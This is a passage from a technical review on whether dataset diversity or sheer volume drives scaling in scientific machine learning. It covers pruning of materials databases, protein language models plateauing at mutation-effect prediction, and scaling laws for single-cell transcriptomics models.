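| Band gap, JARVIS and Materials Project | 25–40% | 25–40% | 25–40% |
| Band gap, OQMD | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The paper's headline figure, that up to 95 percent of the data can be removed, comes from the last row. It is probably so high because most OQMD entries are metals, which have no band gap, and a model doesn't need hundreds of thousands of examples to learn that. For formation energy, ALIGNN needed 30 to 55 percent of the data, generally more than the simpler models. A better model may learn from differences that a weaker one can't use, so some data that looks redundant today could be useful later. However, a set of materials chosen with one model also worked well for the others.

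Careful selection of training data did better than random selection. For formation energy, training on a selected 20 percent of the data gave predictions as accurate as training on a random 90 percent for random forests, 70 percent for XGBoost and 50 percent for ALIGNN. The selected sets contained more of the rare materials, such as those with large band gaps. Error followed a power law in the amount of data when selection was random, but could fall faster with careful selection until no informative materials remained in the pool.

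Li and colleagues then tested the models on materials added to the databases later. Even models trained on all the older data often had errors more than three times as large as on familiar materials, and in the worst case more than seven times as large. Removing 70 to 95 percent of the training set raised the error on new materials by only about 10 percent, so the redundant data did little to prevent these errors.

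Another test compared a model trained on a heavily pruned set from the 2021 version of the Materials Project with one trained on ten times as many materials from the 2018 version. The two did about equally well on 2018 materials, but the model trained on the smaller set did far better on 2021 materials. This is the most direct evidence in the study that variety can outweigh volume. It doesn't show that variety helps with truly unfamiliar materials, though, because the smaller set also came from the 2021 release.

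Redundancy also depended on the property being predicted. Materials selected for predicting formation energy were only slightly better than a random sample for predicting band gaps. Less of the database would therefore be redundant for a model that has to learn many properties at once.

All this pruning came after the calculations had been done. Li and colleagues also tried choosing materials before looking up their properties. They started with 1 or 2 percent of the pool and repeatedly added the materials on which a random forest and an XGBoost model disagreed most. For formation energy, 30 to 35 percent of the pool chosen this way was as good as 70 to 90 percent chosen at random. By that measure, a laboratory could have skipped more than half of its calculations.

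### Electron densities

A more recent study by Hossain, Thiagarajan and colleagues, *Surprisingly High Redundancy in Electronic Structure Data Across Materials* (first posted in July 2025 and revised in October 2026), found even more redundancy in a different kind of data. They trained networks to predict the electron density at each point of a fine grid from the positions of nearby atoms. They studied aluminum, water, an alloy of silicon, germanium and tin, and an alloy of chromium, iron, cobalt and nickel. Each grid point is one training example, and the data for the four-metal alloy alone contain 160 million.

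Researchers compared three ways to remove grid points. The first removes points at random. The second, GraNd, scores each point early in training and keeps the hardest to learn. The third, coverage-centric coreset selection (CCS), uses the same scores but keeps a sample from across the whole range of difficulty.

Randomly removing points did not reduce accuracy until 40 to 80 percent were gone, depending on the material. Keeping only the hardest points performed badly once more than 40 to 60 percent had been removed. CCS maintained the original accuracy with up to 80 or 90 percent removed. Even after CCS removed 99 percent, energies calculated from the predicted densities were within 1 kilocalorie per mole of the DFT values, a common standard of chemical accuracy, for every material except the four-metal alloy.

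These results fit the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, in which a model trained on few examples needs some easy ones. They also suggest that the rarest or hardest cases are poor training data on their own, so a small dataset chosen for variety has to include ordinary cases as well.

Hossain and colleagues then tested the networks on conditions absent from the training data, including crystals with missing atoms, a higher temperature and new alloy compositions. Removing 90 percent of the training points did not noticeably worsen the predictions. With 99 percent removed, predictions were still as good for aluminum and nearly as good for the silicon alloy, but the energy errors for the four-metal alloy rose above the standard.

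The proposed explanation is that the data have few intrinsic dimensions. The network receives 236 or 295 numbers about the atoms around each grid point, but most estimates based on distances between neighboring examples put the intrinsic dimension between 65 and 90. A lower dimension makes physical sense because electron density depends mainly on nearby atoms, and similar local arrangements recur in many places.

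The explanation is hard to reconcile with the manifold account of scaling laws, in which additional data are more valuable when the dimension is lower. If the exponent is 4/d and the dimension d is between 65 and 90, removing 90 percent of the data at random would raise the squared error by only 11 to 15 percent. With d = 8, the error would more than triple. By that reasoning, the data are easy to prune because their dimension is high. Low dimension could still make pruning easier if it let the network reach its minimum error early, after which extra points would add nothing. The error curves for random pruning look more like this second case, since they are flat at first and then rise quickly. Hossain and colleagues claim only a qualitative link between dimension and redundancy.

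Hossain and colleagues pruned grid points, and a single DFT calculation produces the electron density at every grid point in a sample of material. Pruning 99 percent of the points can still leave some from every atomic arrangement, so most of the variety remains, and most of the calculations are still needed. The immediate saving is in training, which became roughly two to six times faster. The researchers took their arrangements at well-separated times to keep them dissimilar, and they argue that an overly fine grid alone is unlikely to explain the redundancy. They suggest using faster, simpler calculations to decide which arrangements deserve a full one, but haven't tested this.

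### One law for diversity and another for size

Pruning changes the size and the composition of a dataset together. To measure their effects separately, researchers need to vary the number of distinct sources while keeping the total amount of data fixed, and vary the amount while keeping the number of sources fixed. Few scientific datasets allow this, but synthetic data do.

Kothapalli, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *PLUREL*, built a generator of artificial relational databases, the kind that businesses use to link tables of customers, products and purchases. Each database has its own tables, links between rows and rules for generating values. They trained a transformer of fixed size to fill in hidden cells, with a separate run for each of 56 combinations of data diversity (8 to 1,024 databases) and data size (0.5 billion to 32 billion tokens processed in training).

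For each number of databases K, they took the lowest loss at any number of tokens, and for each number of tokens D, the lowest loss at any number of databases. They fitted a separate power law to each:

L(K) = C₁ + A₁/K^a and L(D) = C₂ + A₂/D^b

In the experiment, the loss traced a U shape when either the number of tokens or the number of databases increased alone. With few databases, additional tokens eventually made the model overfit to those databases. Adding databases without enough tokens left the model too little data from each, so it underfitted. Increasing both together gave the best results. A single formula with one term for tokens and one for databases, like the two-term law for text, would not have worked, because it assumes that more of either always helps.

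Variety and volume were each worth little without enough of the other, so variety does not simply matter more. The fits are weakly supported, with three constants estimated from six or seven points, but both laws predicted a held-out point at twice the scale reasonably well.

Kothapalli and colleagues also tested the models on real databases. Models trained on 8, 16 or 32 artificial databases tended to get worse with more tokens. Models trained on many more databases improved, but their loss still leveled off, probably because the real databases differed from anything the generator produces. A thousand databases from one generator may be less diverse than one would expect, and the same could be true of a million simulated molecules or galaxies.

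The study is not about science, but its design would suit scientific data well. Researchers have begun to vary the number of cells and the range of cell types separately when training single-cell models. In most scaling studies in physics and chemistry, D is the number of items, regardless of how varied they are. Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues did change the mixture of jets while keeping their number fixed, but their more varied mixture was also closer to the final task.

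### What near-copies are still good for

Defenders of volume can point out that repeated measurements average out noise. In the rat example, where cells from the same animal had a correlation of 0.5, taking 20 cells from each of 10 animals instead of one nearly doubled the effective sample size, from 10 to 19. If the measurements are so noisy that the correlation is only 0.05, the 200 cells are equivalent to 103 independent ones. Spreading them over 20 animals then raises the figure to 138, a much smaller proportional gain than at a correlation of 0.5.

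The materials studies are close to the best case for pruning because their labels come from DFT calculations that give nearly the same answer each time, so a near-copy of an existing result adds almost nothing. Gowri and colleagues worked with single-cell measurements, which miss much of the RNA in each cell, so a second, similar cell may supply some of what the first measurement missed. Finding that 90 percent of a materials database is redundant therefore does not justify discarding 90 percent of the cells in an atlas.

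How redundant a dataset looks also depends on the test set. A random test set from an unbalanced database is unbalanced in the same way, so it mostly measures performance on common cases. The developers of ProGen3, a protein language model, trained versions on data with similar sequences filtered out to different degrees. Arcadia Science reports that the lightly filtered data gave a lower loss on every test set, but the advantage shrank as the test proteins became less similar to the training data. It was 0.329 at 90 percent similarity, 0.105 at 50 percent and 0.076 at 30 percent.

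Arcadia Science interprets the growing gap as a sign of leakage, meaning that the training data contained part of the answer. If so, the loss on close relatives would be a poor guide to performance on new proteins. But even at 30 percent similarity, the near-copies did no harm. The extra sequences are useful to a laboratory that studies variants of a well-known enzyme, because it wants good predictions for close relatives. They would help much less in a search for new kinds of protein, and a loss averaged over a random test set would hide this difference.

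## The view that loss improves while usefulness does not

Protein language models are trained to fill in hidden amino acids, but biologists usually want to know which mutations cause disease or would make an enzyme more stable. People who hold this view accept that the pretraining loss keeps falling as protein models grow, but argue that beyond a moderate size, the lower loss stops improving the answers to these questions. Their best-known case is predicting how mutations affect a protein's function.

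### Scoring a mutation without laboratory data

The usual method is "zero-shot", meaning that the model never trains on laboratory measurements of mutations. It relies on natural selection instead. Organisms with harmful mutations tend to leave fewer descendants, so an amino acid that rarely appears in a given setting is probably harmful there. If so, a model that predicts natural proteins well should give low probabilities to harmful mutations.

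To score a mutation, a researcher hides the amino acid at that position and lets the model assign a probability to each of the 20 possibilities. The score compares two of them:

score = ln p(mutant | rest of the protein) − ln p(original | rest of the protein)

Suppose the model gives the original amino acid, leucine, a probability of 0.60, the similar isoleucine 0.15, and the very different proline 0.003. Changing leucine to isoleucine then scores −1.4 and changing it to proline scores −5.3, so proline should do more damage. A score of zero means the mutant looks as good as the original. For a protein with several mutations, the researcher adds up the scores, which leaves out most interactions between the mutations.

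Biologists can check these scores with deep mutational scanning, in which they make many variants of one protein and measure how well each works. ProteinGym, the standard benchmark, collects such experiments. *ProtLingo* (2026) uses a version with 217 experiments and about 2.4 million variants. Accuracy on each experiment is the Spearman correlation between scores and measurements, which is 1 if they rank the variants in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

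### Where larger models stop helping

Pascal Notin, who led the development of ProteinGym, argued in a 2025 essay that protein language models had hit a scaling wall, according to a review by the blogger arogozhnikov (2026). In several model families, accuracy leveled off at around 1 billion parameters and declined beyond about 5 billion. The leading methods combined a protein's 3D structure with an alignment, which lines up versions of the same protein from many species to show which amino acids have survived evolution at each position. Even very simple methods of this kind beat language models with billions of parameters. Evo and Evo 2, which were trained on DNA, ranked near the bottom.

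The ranking looked much the same in September 2026. The table gives correlations for some of the methods listed in *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026), which introduced VenusREM2.

| Method | Information used | One mutation | Five or more mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VenusREM2 | sequence, structure, alignment | 0.576 | 0.473 |
| AIDO Protein-RAG (16 billion parameters) | structure, alignment | 0.527 | 0.414 |
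| ProSST | sequence, structure | 0.521 | 0.332 |
| RSALOR | structure, alignment | 0.474 | 0.453 |
| GEMME | alignment | 0.448 | 0.414 |
| ESM-2 (650 million parameters) | sequence | 0.422 | 0.218 |

ESM-2, Meta's widely used protein language model, ranked 45th. RSALOR beat it using little more than how much each position varies between species and how exposed it is to the surrounding water. AIDO Protein-RAG, a very large model, ranked near the top, but ProSST scored within 0.006 of it on single mutations with only 110 million parameters.

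A ranking of different methods can't isolate the effect of model size, so comparisons within one model family are more informative. *Long-context Protein Language Modeling Using Bidirectional Mamba with Shared Projection Layers* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.414 for ESM-2 with 650 million parameters and 0.406 with 3 billion, each with an uncertainty of 0.011. On another measure, which rewards placing the best variants at the top of the list, the larger model scored slightly higher (0.755 against 0.747). These results show that performance plateaued but did not decline.

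The evidence for a decline comes from the largest models. The 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 does worse than both of those versions. In the xTrimoPGLM family, the model with 3 billion parameters beats those with 10 and 100 billion, and in the ProGen3 family, models with 1 and 3 billion beat those with 10 and 46 billion. Different teams built the three families, so a flaw in one training run probably doesn't explain the decline. *No Generation without Representation* (Eris, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.390 for a model with 309 million parameters, which is competitive with models that took 50 to 200 times as much compute to train.

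According to arogozhnikov, the difference from language is in what the training data contain. People have written about almost every problem they might ask a language model to solve, often with worked examples, so learning to predict text includes learning about those problems. A protein database lists sequences but seldom records how stable each protein is or what it binds to. A model can therefore lower its loss just by memorizing more protein families.

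Two cases in arogozhnikov's review fit this view. ProSST's loss kept falling as the model grew, but its accuracy on mutations peaked at around 110 million parameters. AMPLIFY reached a lower loss than ESM-2, a larger and more expensive model. Yet when researchers added the same structural training to both, ESM-2 did better on downstream tasks. The AMPLIFY comparison is weaker evidence because the loss was measured on a set of human proteins, and how models rank on such a set depends heavily on how closely it resembles their training data.

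### How a better predictor becomes a worse guide

Across hundreds of mutational scans, Gordon, Lu and Abbeel found in *Protein Language Model Fitness is a Matter of Preference* that models predicted the effects of mutations poorly when they gave the unmutated protein a very low or very high likelihood.

*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to explain why large models do worse. It compares six versions of ESM-2, from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, on 154 ProteinGym experiments with about 487,000 single mutations.

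Larger models reach a lower loss, so they usually give natural proteins higher likelihoods. But the 20 probabilities at a position must add up to one, so a higher probability for the original amino acid leaves less for the mutants. If the model gives every amino acid 5 percent, all mutations score 0. If it gives the original 30 percent and divides the rest equally, each mutation scores −2.1. At 99 percent, each scores −7.5. At either extreme, the model scores nearly all mutations alike, as harmless when the original's probability is very low and as harmful when it is very high.

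Hou and colleagues illustrate this with PTEN, a human protein that helps prevent cancer. In experiments, about 20 percent of its mutations are clearly harmful and most of the rest do little damage. The smallest ESM-2 model gave scores close to zero, while the largest gave strongly negative scores to most mutations. The 150-million-parameter version reproduced the split between harmful and harmless mutations. Its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with measurements of growth and 0.46 with measurements of stability, whereas the smallest and largest versions were below 0.3 on both.

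Low scores can't be the whole explanation, because the Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the mutations. Tripling every score would leave the correlation unchanged, so the order must change too. Hou and colleagues separately measured how well the models ranked the positions in a protein by their sensitivity to mutation and how well they ranked the 19 possible substitutions at a single position. The ranking of substitutions improved steadily as the original amino acid's probability rose, but the ranking of positions was best at a moderate likelihood and got worse on either side.

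That makes sense if a very confident model gives almost every position a probability near one, because its probabilities then barely distinguish the positions that tolerate change from those that don't. Most of the accuracy of today's models comes from ranking positions. No model in ProteinGym has an average correlation above 0.3 for ranking the substitutions at a single position.

Across the 154 experiments, accuracy peaked when the model's loss on the original protein was about 1.2 nats per amino acid, meaning that the model typically assigned the correct amino acid a probability of about 0.3. ESM-2 models of all sizes did about equally well on proteins near that loss. Size therefore seems to affect accuracy mainly by changing the likelihood a model assigns to a protein, and medium-sized models leave more proteins in the range where accuracy is highest. Several models with other designs,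 including some that use 3D structure, peaked at a similar loss.

Hou and colleagues compared ESM-2 with a simple model that counts how often each amino acid appears at each position in an alignment. The more closely ESM-2's probabilities matched those counts, the better it predicted the effects of mutations. The match was closest at moderate likelihoods, but a moderate likelihood, such as 0.3, is not useful in itself. The counting model alone had an average correlation of about 0.36, not far below ESM-2's. Models trained on a single protein family, such as EVE, showed no decline in performance at high likelihoods.

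EVE's probabilities also reflect the importance of a position more accurately than those of the largest ESM-2 model. In the 10% of positions where EVE was most confident, an average of 12.8 of the 19 possible substitutions were harmful, compared with 9.0 in the 10% where ESM-2 was most confident. In the 10% where each model was least confident, the averages were 1.6 for EVE and 3.9 for ESM-2.

Random choices made during training also affect the likelihoods. Hou and colleagues examined five copies of ESM-1v, an earlier model, that differed only in those choices. For about 10 percent of the proteins, the loss differed by more than 0.5 nats between copies. One copy gave the amino acids of the mouse protein Mafg a typical probability of 0.33 and another gave them 0.10, so neither number can be a reliable measure of how well the protein works.

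Most of this evidence is a correlation across proteins, and proteins with moderate likelihoods could be easier to predict for some other reason. Hou and colleagues ruled out one other explanation for the drop, that it comes from proteins with too many relatives in the training data. A sharper test would be to compare copies of a model that differ only by chance and see whether, for each protein, the copy that assigns it a moderate likelihood predicts best.

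An older explanation, from Weinstein and colleagues in 2022, is that larger models do worse because they estimate the distribution of natural sequences more accurately. That distribution reflects ancestry and chance as well as function, so even a perfect model of it would be an imperfect guide to the effects of mutations. Hou and colleagues reply that this can't be the only cause, because ESM-2's likelihood for a whole protein hardly matches what the protein's relatives suggest. If Weinstein and colleagues are right, lowering the loss on the same databases will never be enough. If noisy likelihoods are the main problem, a better training method could fix it, and Hou and colleagues suggest rewarding models for agreeing with alignments during training.

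Their account also explains why viral proteins are an exception, with larger models predicting their mutations better. These proteins are scarce in the databases, so their likelihoods start low and scale raises them toward the useful range. The same seems to hold for proteins designed from scratch. Whether scale helps may therefore depend on the protein as much as on the model, and an average over ProteinGym mixes proteins that gain with others that lose. If the explanation is right, predictions for viral proteins should also get worse once models are large enough.

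### Whether the fault lies in the read-out

Researchers can also get information from a model through its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each amino acid in its context, rather than through likelihoods. The largest ESM-2 model uses 5,120 numbers per amino acid, and the 650-million-parameter version uses 1,280. If the embeddings of larger models contain more useful information, the decline on ProteinGym is a fault of the scoring method and is weaker evidence about the effect of scale.

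In a 2024 paper on feature reuse, Francesca-Zhoufan Li and colleagues studied which downstream tasks benefit from the embeddings of larger protein models. They found that the benefit depends largely on the task, and that many predictions rely on simple features that models learn early.

Catrina, Bepler and colleagues start from that result in *Reverse Distillation* (2026). They suspect that small models have room only for common patterns, such as which stretches of a protein repel water, while large models add rarer patterns and mix the two, making the useful part hard for a simple predictor to separate. Their method starts with the embedding from the smallest ESM-2 model and uses a linear formula to predict the embedding from the next larger one. It then appends the main components of what the formula misses to the smaller embedding. Repeating this up to the largest model produces a list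 of 5,120 numbers, the first 2,560 of which are identical to the list for the 3-billion-parameter model.

To test it, Catrina and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts a mutation's effect from the change in the embedding at the mutated position. They trained it on 80 percent of the measured single mutations in each experiment. The table shows average correlations over 28 ProteinGym experiments, for the remaining single mutations and for double mutations.

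| Parameters | Single, original | Single, reverse-distilled | Double, original | Double, reverse-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 million | 0.879 | 0.885 | 0.672 | 0.688 |
| 3 billion | 0.881 | 0.893 | 0.672 | 0.697 |
| 15 billion | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.714 | 0.720 |

Without reverse distillation, the largest ESM-2 beat the 3-billion-parameter version on single mutations in 26 of the 28 experiments. Replacing the likelihood with a regression on laboratory data was therefore enough to remove the decline. Reverse distillation added a smaller gain and made improvement with size more consistent. It raised the number of experiments in which the 3-billion-parameter version beat the 650-million-parameter one from 15 to 26.

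Part of that steadiness follows from the design, since each larger embedding includes all the smaller ones. Combining several models may also help, whatever the method. Catrina and colleagues tried simply joining the embeddings of all sizes and compressing the result. This beat their main method in 62 to 76 percent of comparisons, although it improved less consistently with size.

These correlations are far higher than the 0.41 of the zero-shot test because the regression was fitted to most of the single mutations in the same protein. A laboratory with no measurements yet can't use the regression. Large models may also lose their advantage when datasets are small. A 2025 study by Vieira, Handojo and Wilke found that medium-sized models perform well when researchers adapt them to datasets of realistic size.

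A new read-out doesn't always restore scaling, either. VespaG is a small network that takes ESM-2's embeddings and learns to reproduce the output of GEMME, the alignment method in the ranking above. It scored 0.456 on single mutations, higher than ESM-2's own likelihoods. But according to arogozhnikov, it did best with the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and got worse with larger ones. One possible reason is that its training target came from alignments, so anything in the larger models that alignments miss wouldn't have helped it match that target.

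The correction by Pugh and colleagues made the largest models the most accurate. It is stronger evidence that likelihoods can be repaired because it needs no laboratory data. It scores the same mutation in several related proteins that face similar evolutionary pressures, then averages the results. Averaging partly cancels out the accidents of each protein's history and keeps the effect of the mutation, which fits the finding that likelihoods are noisy. The correction also uses related sequences, so the corrected model has some of the information that gives alignment methods their advantage. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* (2026) goes further and disputes that models trained only on sequences are inherently limited. Its method lets ESM models learn from one another.

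*Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* describes ProGen3, a family of models with up to 46 billion parameters, trained on up to 1.5 trillion amino acids. Before further training, accuracy in predicting the effects of mutations often peaked at around 3 billion parameters. After the developers fine-tuned the models on laboratory measurements, accuracy usually kept improving with size.

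### Structure and design

Scale may also help less with predicting mutations than with most other tasks. Catrina and colleagues trained predictors of other protein properties on the same embeddings. The table gives the results for the original ESM-2 models, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Property | 650 million | 3 billion | 15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
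| Local structure, 3 classes | 0.831 | 0.791 | 0.845 |
| Local structure, 8 classes | 0.365 | 0.379 | 0.418 |
| Binding of metal ions | 0.881 | 0.893 | 0.900 |
| Location in the cell | 0.709 | 0.705 | 0.745 |
| Motion of the protein | 0.343 | 0.369 | 0.368 |

The largest model beat the smallest on all five properties, but only two improved with each increase in model size. The gains were also small for a 23-fold increase in parameters. Catrina and colleagues cite work in which the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 predicted which amino acids touch in the folded protein about as well as the largest ESM-2 did.

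Newer protein language models can compete with specialized structure predictors. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that a model from the research organization Biohub correctly predicted how antibodies attach to their targets in 50 percent of test cases, against 47 percent for AlphaFold 3. The Biohub model used a single sequence, while AlphaFold 3 also relies on an alignment. The result is useful, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of model size from the effects of better data and training.

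The case for larger models in protein design rests mostly on ProGen3. Its larger versions generated viable proteins from more families than the smaller ones did, which is useful to someone looking for an unfamiliar protein to start from. However, the larger versions' proteins were only slightly better in how well cells produce them, which matters in the laboratory.

Protein designers often need to change many amino acids at once, but sequence-only models are weak at predicting the effects of such changes. The correlation for ESM-2 falls from 0.422 with one mutation to 0.218 with five or more. *Simple baselines rival protein language models in mutation-dense design of function tasks* tested whether models trained on variants with few mutations could predict the effects of many. Conventional methods did about as well as widely used protein language models.

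## Does a plateau mean too little data or too small a model?

Protein models stopped getting better at predicting mutations as they grew, but for models of individual cells, the debate is mostly about the amount of data. Public collections now cover more than 100 million cells, yet several groups have found that a model trained on a small part of one does about as well as a model trained on all of it. In *Evaluating the role of pretraining dataset size and diversity*, DenAdel, Hughes and colleagues (2026) conclude that these models, unlike language models, follow no clear data scaling law. Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026) reply in *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* that such plateaus can appear because the models are too small.

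The data come from single-cell RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA molecules each gene has produced in one cell and so shows which genes are active. A human cell's record is a list of about 20,000 counts, most of them zero. In pretraining, the model usually predicts hidden values from the remaining ones. Biologists then use it to identify cell types, combine data from different laboratories (batch integration) or predict how a cell responds to switching off a gene (perturbation prediction).

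### Plateaus in the number of cells

DenAdel and colleagues ran the largest test of dataset size. They pretrained 400 models with five architectures on data from a collection of 22.2 million cells, and ran 6,400 experiments with them. They studied the diversity of the training cells as well as their number, and tested the models with and without further training on each task. Performance tended to level off with a fraction of the cells in current training collections. DenAdel and colleagues advise developers to balance model size, data and compute rather than increase all three.

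The "learning saturation point" is the dataset size at which a model reaches 95 percent of its best performance on a task. A score that starts high meets this threshold easily. Suppose a model identifies 77 percent of cells correctly after training on 200,000 cells and 80 percent after training on 20 million. Since 95 percent of 80 is 76, the model counts as saturated at 200,000 cells, even though its error falls from 23 to 20 percent with more data. A power law with an exponent of 0.03 would produce the same improvement, and some jet taggers have exponents not much larger than that. It is therefore hard to distinguish a very shallow scaling law from no scaling law with this measure.

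Gowri and colleagues found early saturation with a different measure, how much information a model's representation contains about a fact withheld from training. Most of their models came within one bit of their limit with fewer than 10,000 distinct cells, although the datasets held between about 100,000 and 10 million. One bit is a loose margin, though, roughly the gap between their two neural networks, Geneformer and the better-performing scVI. Unlike most other studies, theirs gave the smaller datasets more epochs, so all models of the same kind had about the same amount of training. The curve therefore reflects the number of distinct cells rather than the length of training.

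The plateau also appears in the pretraining task itself. Geneformer is a transformer that receives each cell as a list of genes ranked by their activity. In *Assessing scale and predictive diversity in models for single-cell transcriptomics*, Chen, Schmidt and Henao (2026) retrained it on 10,000 to 30 million cells. Its accuracy at predicting hidden genes improved little beyond about one million cells, and models trained on one million often matched or beat those trained on 30 million.

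They also modified Geneformer, which often predicts the same gene at several positions in one cell even though each gene can appear only once. Their version, GF-CAB, discourages these repeats. Trained on one million cells, it had the best average ranking across their downstream tests. The larger dataset still had a small advantage on two tasks whose data came from the pretraining collection. The original Geneformer, trained on 30 million cells, did best on both.

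As Chen, Schmidt and Henao acknowledge, a random million cells drawn from 30 million still come from nearly all the same tissues and studies, so the smaller dataset kept most of the diversity. Their result suggests that the other 29 million cells were largely redundant, which fits the idea of a small effective sample size. A million cells from only a few sources would be less diverse, so the result doesn't show that biologists could have stopped after measuring those.

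### Where larger models and newer data helped

The developers of Geneformer are more optimistic about scale. In *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) assembled data from about 104 million human cells, or 150 billion gene tokens, removing duplicate studies and limiting each tissue to a quarter of the data. The loss on held-out cells fell as a power law in the number of parameters. However, they tested only five models over a narrow range, from 38 to 316 million parameters, and did not vary the amount of data alongside model size.

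On four tasks about the roles of genes, the larger models also needed less task-specific training to beat conventional methods. The 316-million-parameter model needed none, the 104-million-parameter model needed a few examples, and the original Geneformer, with 10 million parameters, needed full fine-tuning. The original had also trained on an older, smaller dataset, so only the comparison between the two newer models isolates the effect of size.

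To test the value of newer data, Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues trained two models, each with about 40 million parameters, on the same number of gene tokens. One used their 2021 collection of 30 million cells, and the other used a sample of the new, more diverse collection. The model trained on the new data had a lower pretraining loss. Diversity may explain this, but the researchers note that newer instruments also detect more genes per cell. The comparison also appears to use each model's loss on its own data, and some datasets are easier to predict than others. The result suggests that diversity helps, but testing both models on the same cells would give much stronger evidence.

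Other studies report gains from larger models. *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* (Rizvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) represents each cell as a "sentence" of gene names and reports consistent improvements up to 27 billion parameters. The training data also included biological text, so the gains may not come from the cell data alone.

In *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained transformers of six sizes to predict hidden gene values in a much smaller dataset of 200,000 cells and 512 genes. The mean squared error fit a power law with an exponent of 0.266 and a floor of 1.44. Nearly 80 percent of the improvement came between the two smallest models, with 533 and about 10,000 parameters. The error then fell slowly from 1.60 to 1.46 at 19 million parameters, but was 1.48 at 101 million.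 Every model used the same learning rate, which may have worsened the largest model's result, so this is poor evidence about the size at which larger models stop helping.

Kendiukhov also trained the 19-million-parameter model on 25,000 to 200,000 cells and found almost no change in error. Every run had the same number of steps and processed about 1.9 million cells, including repeats, so the model went through the smallest dataset about 85 times and the largest about 11 times. Kendiukhov considers the result inconclusive because the number of passes differed. The result still shows that eight times as many distinct cells brought almost no benefit at this length of training, though they might matter more in a longer run.

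### More contexts or more cells

Perturbation prediction seems to benefit most from more varied data. In *X-Cell*, Wang, Karimzadeh and colleagues measured 25.6 million cells in which they had turned down individual genes, across 16 contexts such as cancer cell lines and stem cells. They trained models with up to 4.9 billion parameters and report a power law with an exponent similar to that of language models. According to Sharipov and colleagues, that law describes the training loss. *X-Cell*'s appendix compares models with up to 3.1 billion parameters and shows that the correlation between predicted and measured changes in the most affected genes stopped improving at about 1.6 billion. Wang and colleagues attribute this to limited diversity in the data, which had only about 10,700 distinct combinations of perturbation and context.

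This plateau is evidence of a limit in the data. It appeared as the model grew, so too small a model can't explain it, and for a very large model only the data penalty and the floor remain. The plateau can't show whether more cells of the same kind would have helped as much as new contexts.

A second-hand account, ZenML's *Data-Centric AI for Virtual Cell Modeling and Drug Discovery* (2026), describes an earlier plateau in the same project. On a public collection of 168 million cells, the test loss reportedly stopped falling at 1.5 billion parameters while the training loss kept falling, which suggests memorization. Xaira Therapeutics, the company behind X-Cell, then spent tens of millions of dollars on perturbation experiments, and larger models began to help again. If the account is accurate, a much smaller but more informative dataset ended the plateau.

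Dibaeinia, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Virtual Cells Need Context, Not Just Scale*, argue that models of perturbed cells fail mainly because their training data cover too few biological contexts. According to Sharipov and colleagues, the paper's main experiment kept the architecture fixed and compared perturbations with the same number of training cells. The model predicted a perturbation's effects significantly better if its training data included that perturbation in more contexts, while the raw number of cells mattered only weakly.

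This is the most direct evidence that variety matters more than volume for single-cell models. The same model did better when the same number of cells came from more contexts, which a lack of capacity doesn't easily explain. However, the experiment used one model size, so a larger model might have made better use of additional cells.

Adding training data does not always improve a model. In *Consequences of training data composition for deep learning models in single-cell biology*, Nadig, Thoutam and colleagues found that models of blood-cell formation generalized poorly to cell types absent from training. Adding cancer cells to a training set of healthy cells did not necessarily improve predictions for other cancer cells, but adding embryonic stem cells as they developed into other types did improve performance on unfamiliar data. One possible reason is that developing cells pass through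 many intermediate states, whereas each cancer may be abnormal in its own way.

### The capacity-bottleneck reply

Sharipov and colleagues point out that none of these studies varied model size and data independently and fitted both in one law. They built a grid to do so. A separate network first compresses each cell's 18,080 gene values into eight codes, each chosen from 256 possibilities. A transformer then receives the codes of 32 cells of the same type in a row and predicts each next code. The researchers trained five sizes of transformer and chose a learning rate for each. They used 22 combinations of model size and data to fit the law:

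L = 2.90 + 20,500/N^0.81 + 4,280/D^0.57

D is the number of cells processed in training, including repeats. The table gives losses computed from the formula. The last column shows how many cells it takes for the data penalty to fall to the level of the model penalty.

| Parameters | Loss at 38.1 million cells | Loss at 362 million cells | Limit with unlimited cells | Cells at which the penalties are equal |
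|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.31 million | 3.33 | 3.18 | 3.13 | 32 million |
| 4.43 million | 3.19 | 3.04 | 2.98 | 180 million |
| 10.5 million | 3.15 | 3.00 | 2.94 | 600 million |
| 20.5 million | 3.13 | 2.98 | 2.92 | 1.6 billion |
| 83.9 million | 3.11 | 2.96 | 2.91 | 12 billion |

With 1.31 million parameters, the model penalty is 0.227. Raising D from 38.1 to 362 million cells cuts the data penalty from 0.204 to 0.057 and the loss from 3.33 to 3.18. The curve then levels off, because more cells cannot bring the loss below 3.13. With 83.9 million parameters, the limit is 2.91, close to the floor of 2.90. Sharipov and colleagues call the small model's plateau a capacity bottleneck and argue that researchers who keep model size fixed could easily mistake it for a limit in the data.

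Sharipov and colleagues also tested the law on four runs held out of the fit, with measured losses from 3.44 to 2.95 nats. It predicted each loss within 0.5 percent. The largest error was 0.012 nats, small compared with the half-nat range. The exponents imply that the best model size grows as C^0.41 and the best number of cells as C^0.59, so a somewhat larger share of any new compute should go to data than for text. By the fitted law, a model with 20.5 million parameters should train on about 850 million cells. That is around 40 cells, or more than 300 codes, per parameter, so following the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would leave the model badly undertrained.

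### Does the reply explain the plateaus?

The formula does not quite support the argument. In every row of the table, going from 38.1 million to 362 million cells lowers the loss by the same 0.15 nats. The two-term law adds the two penalties, so the benefit of more data doesn't depend on model size. A small model's curve levels off at a higher loss, but no sooner. The improvement is a smaller share of the loss above the floor for small models, 34 percent for the smallest compared with 70 percent for the largest.

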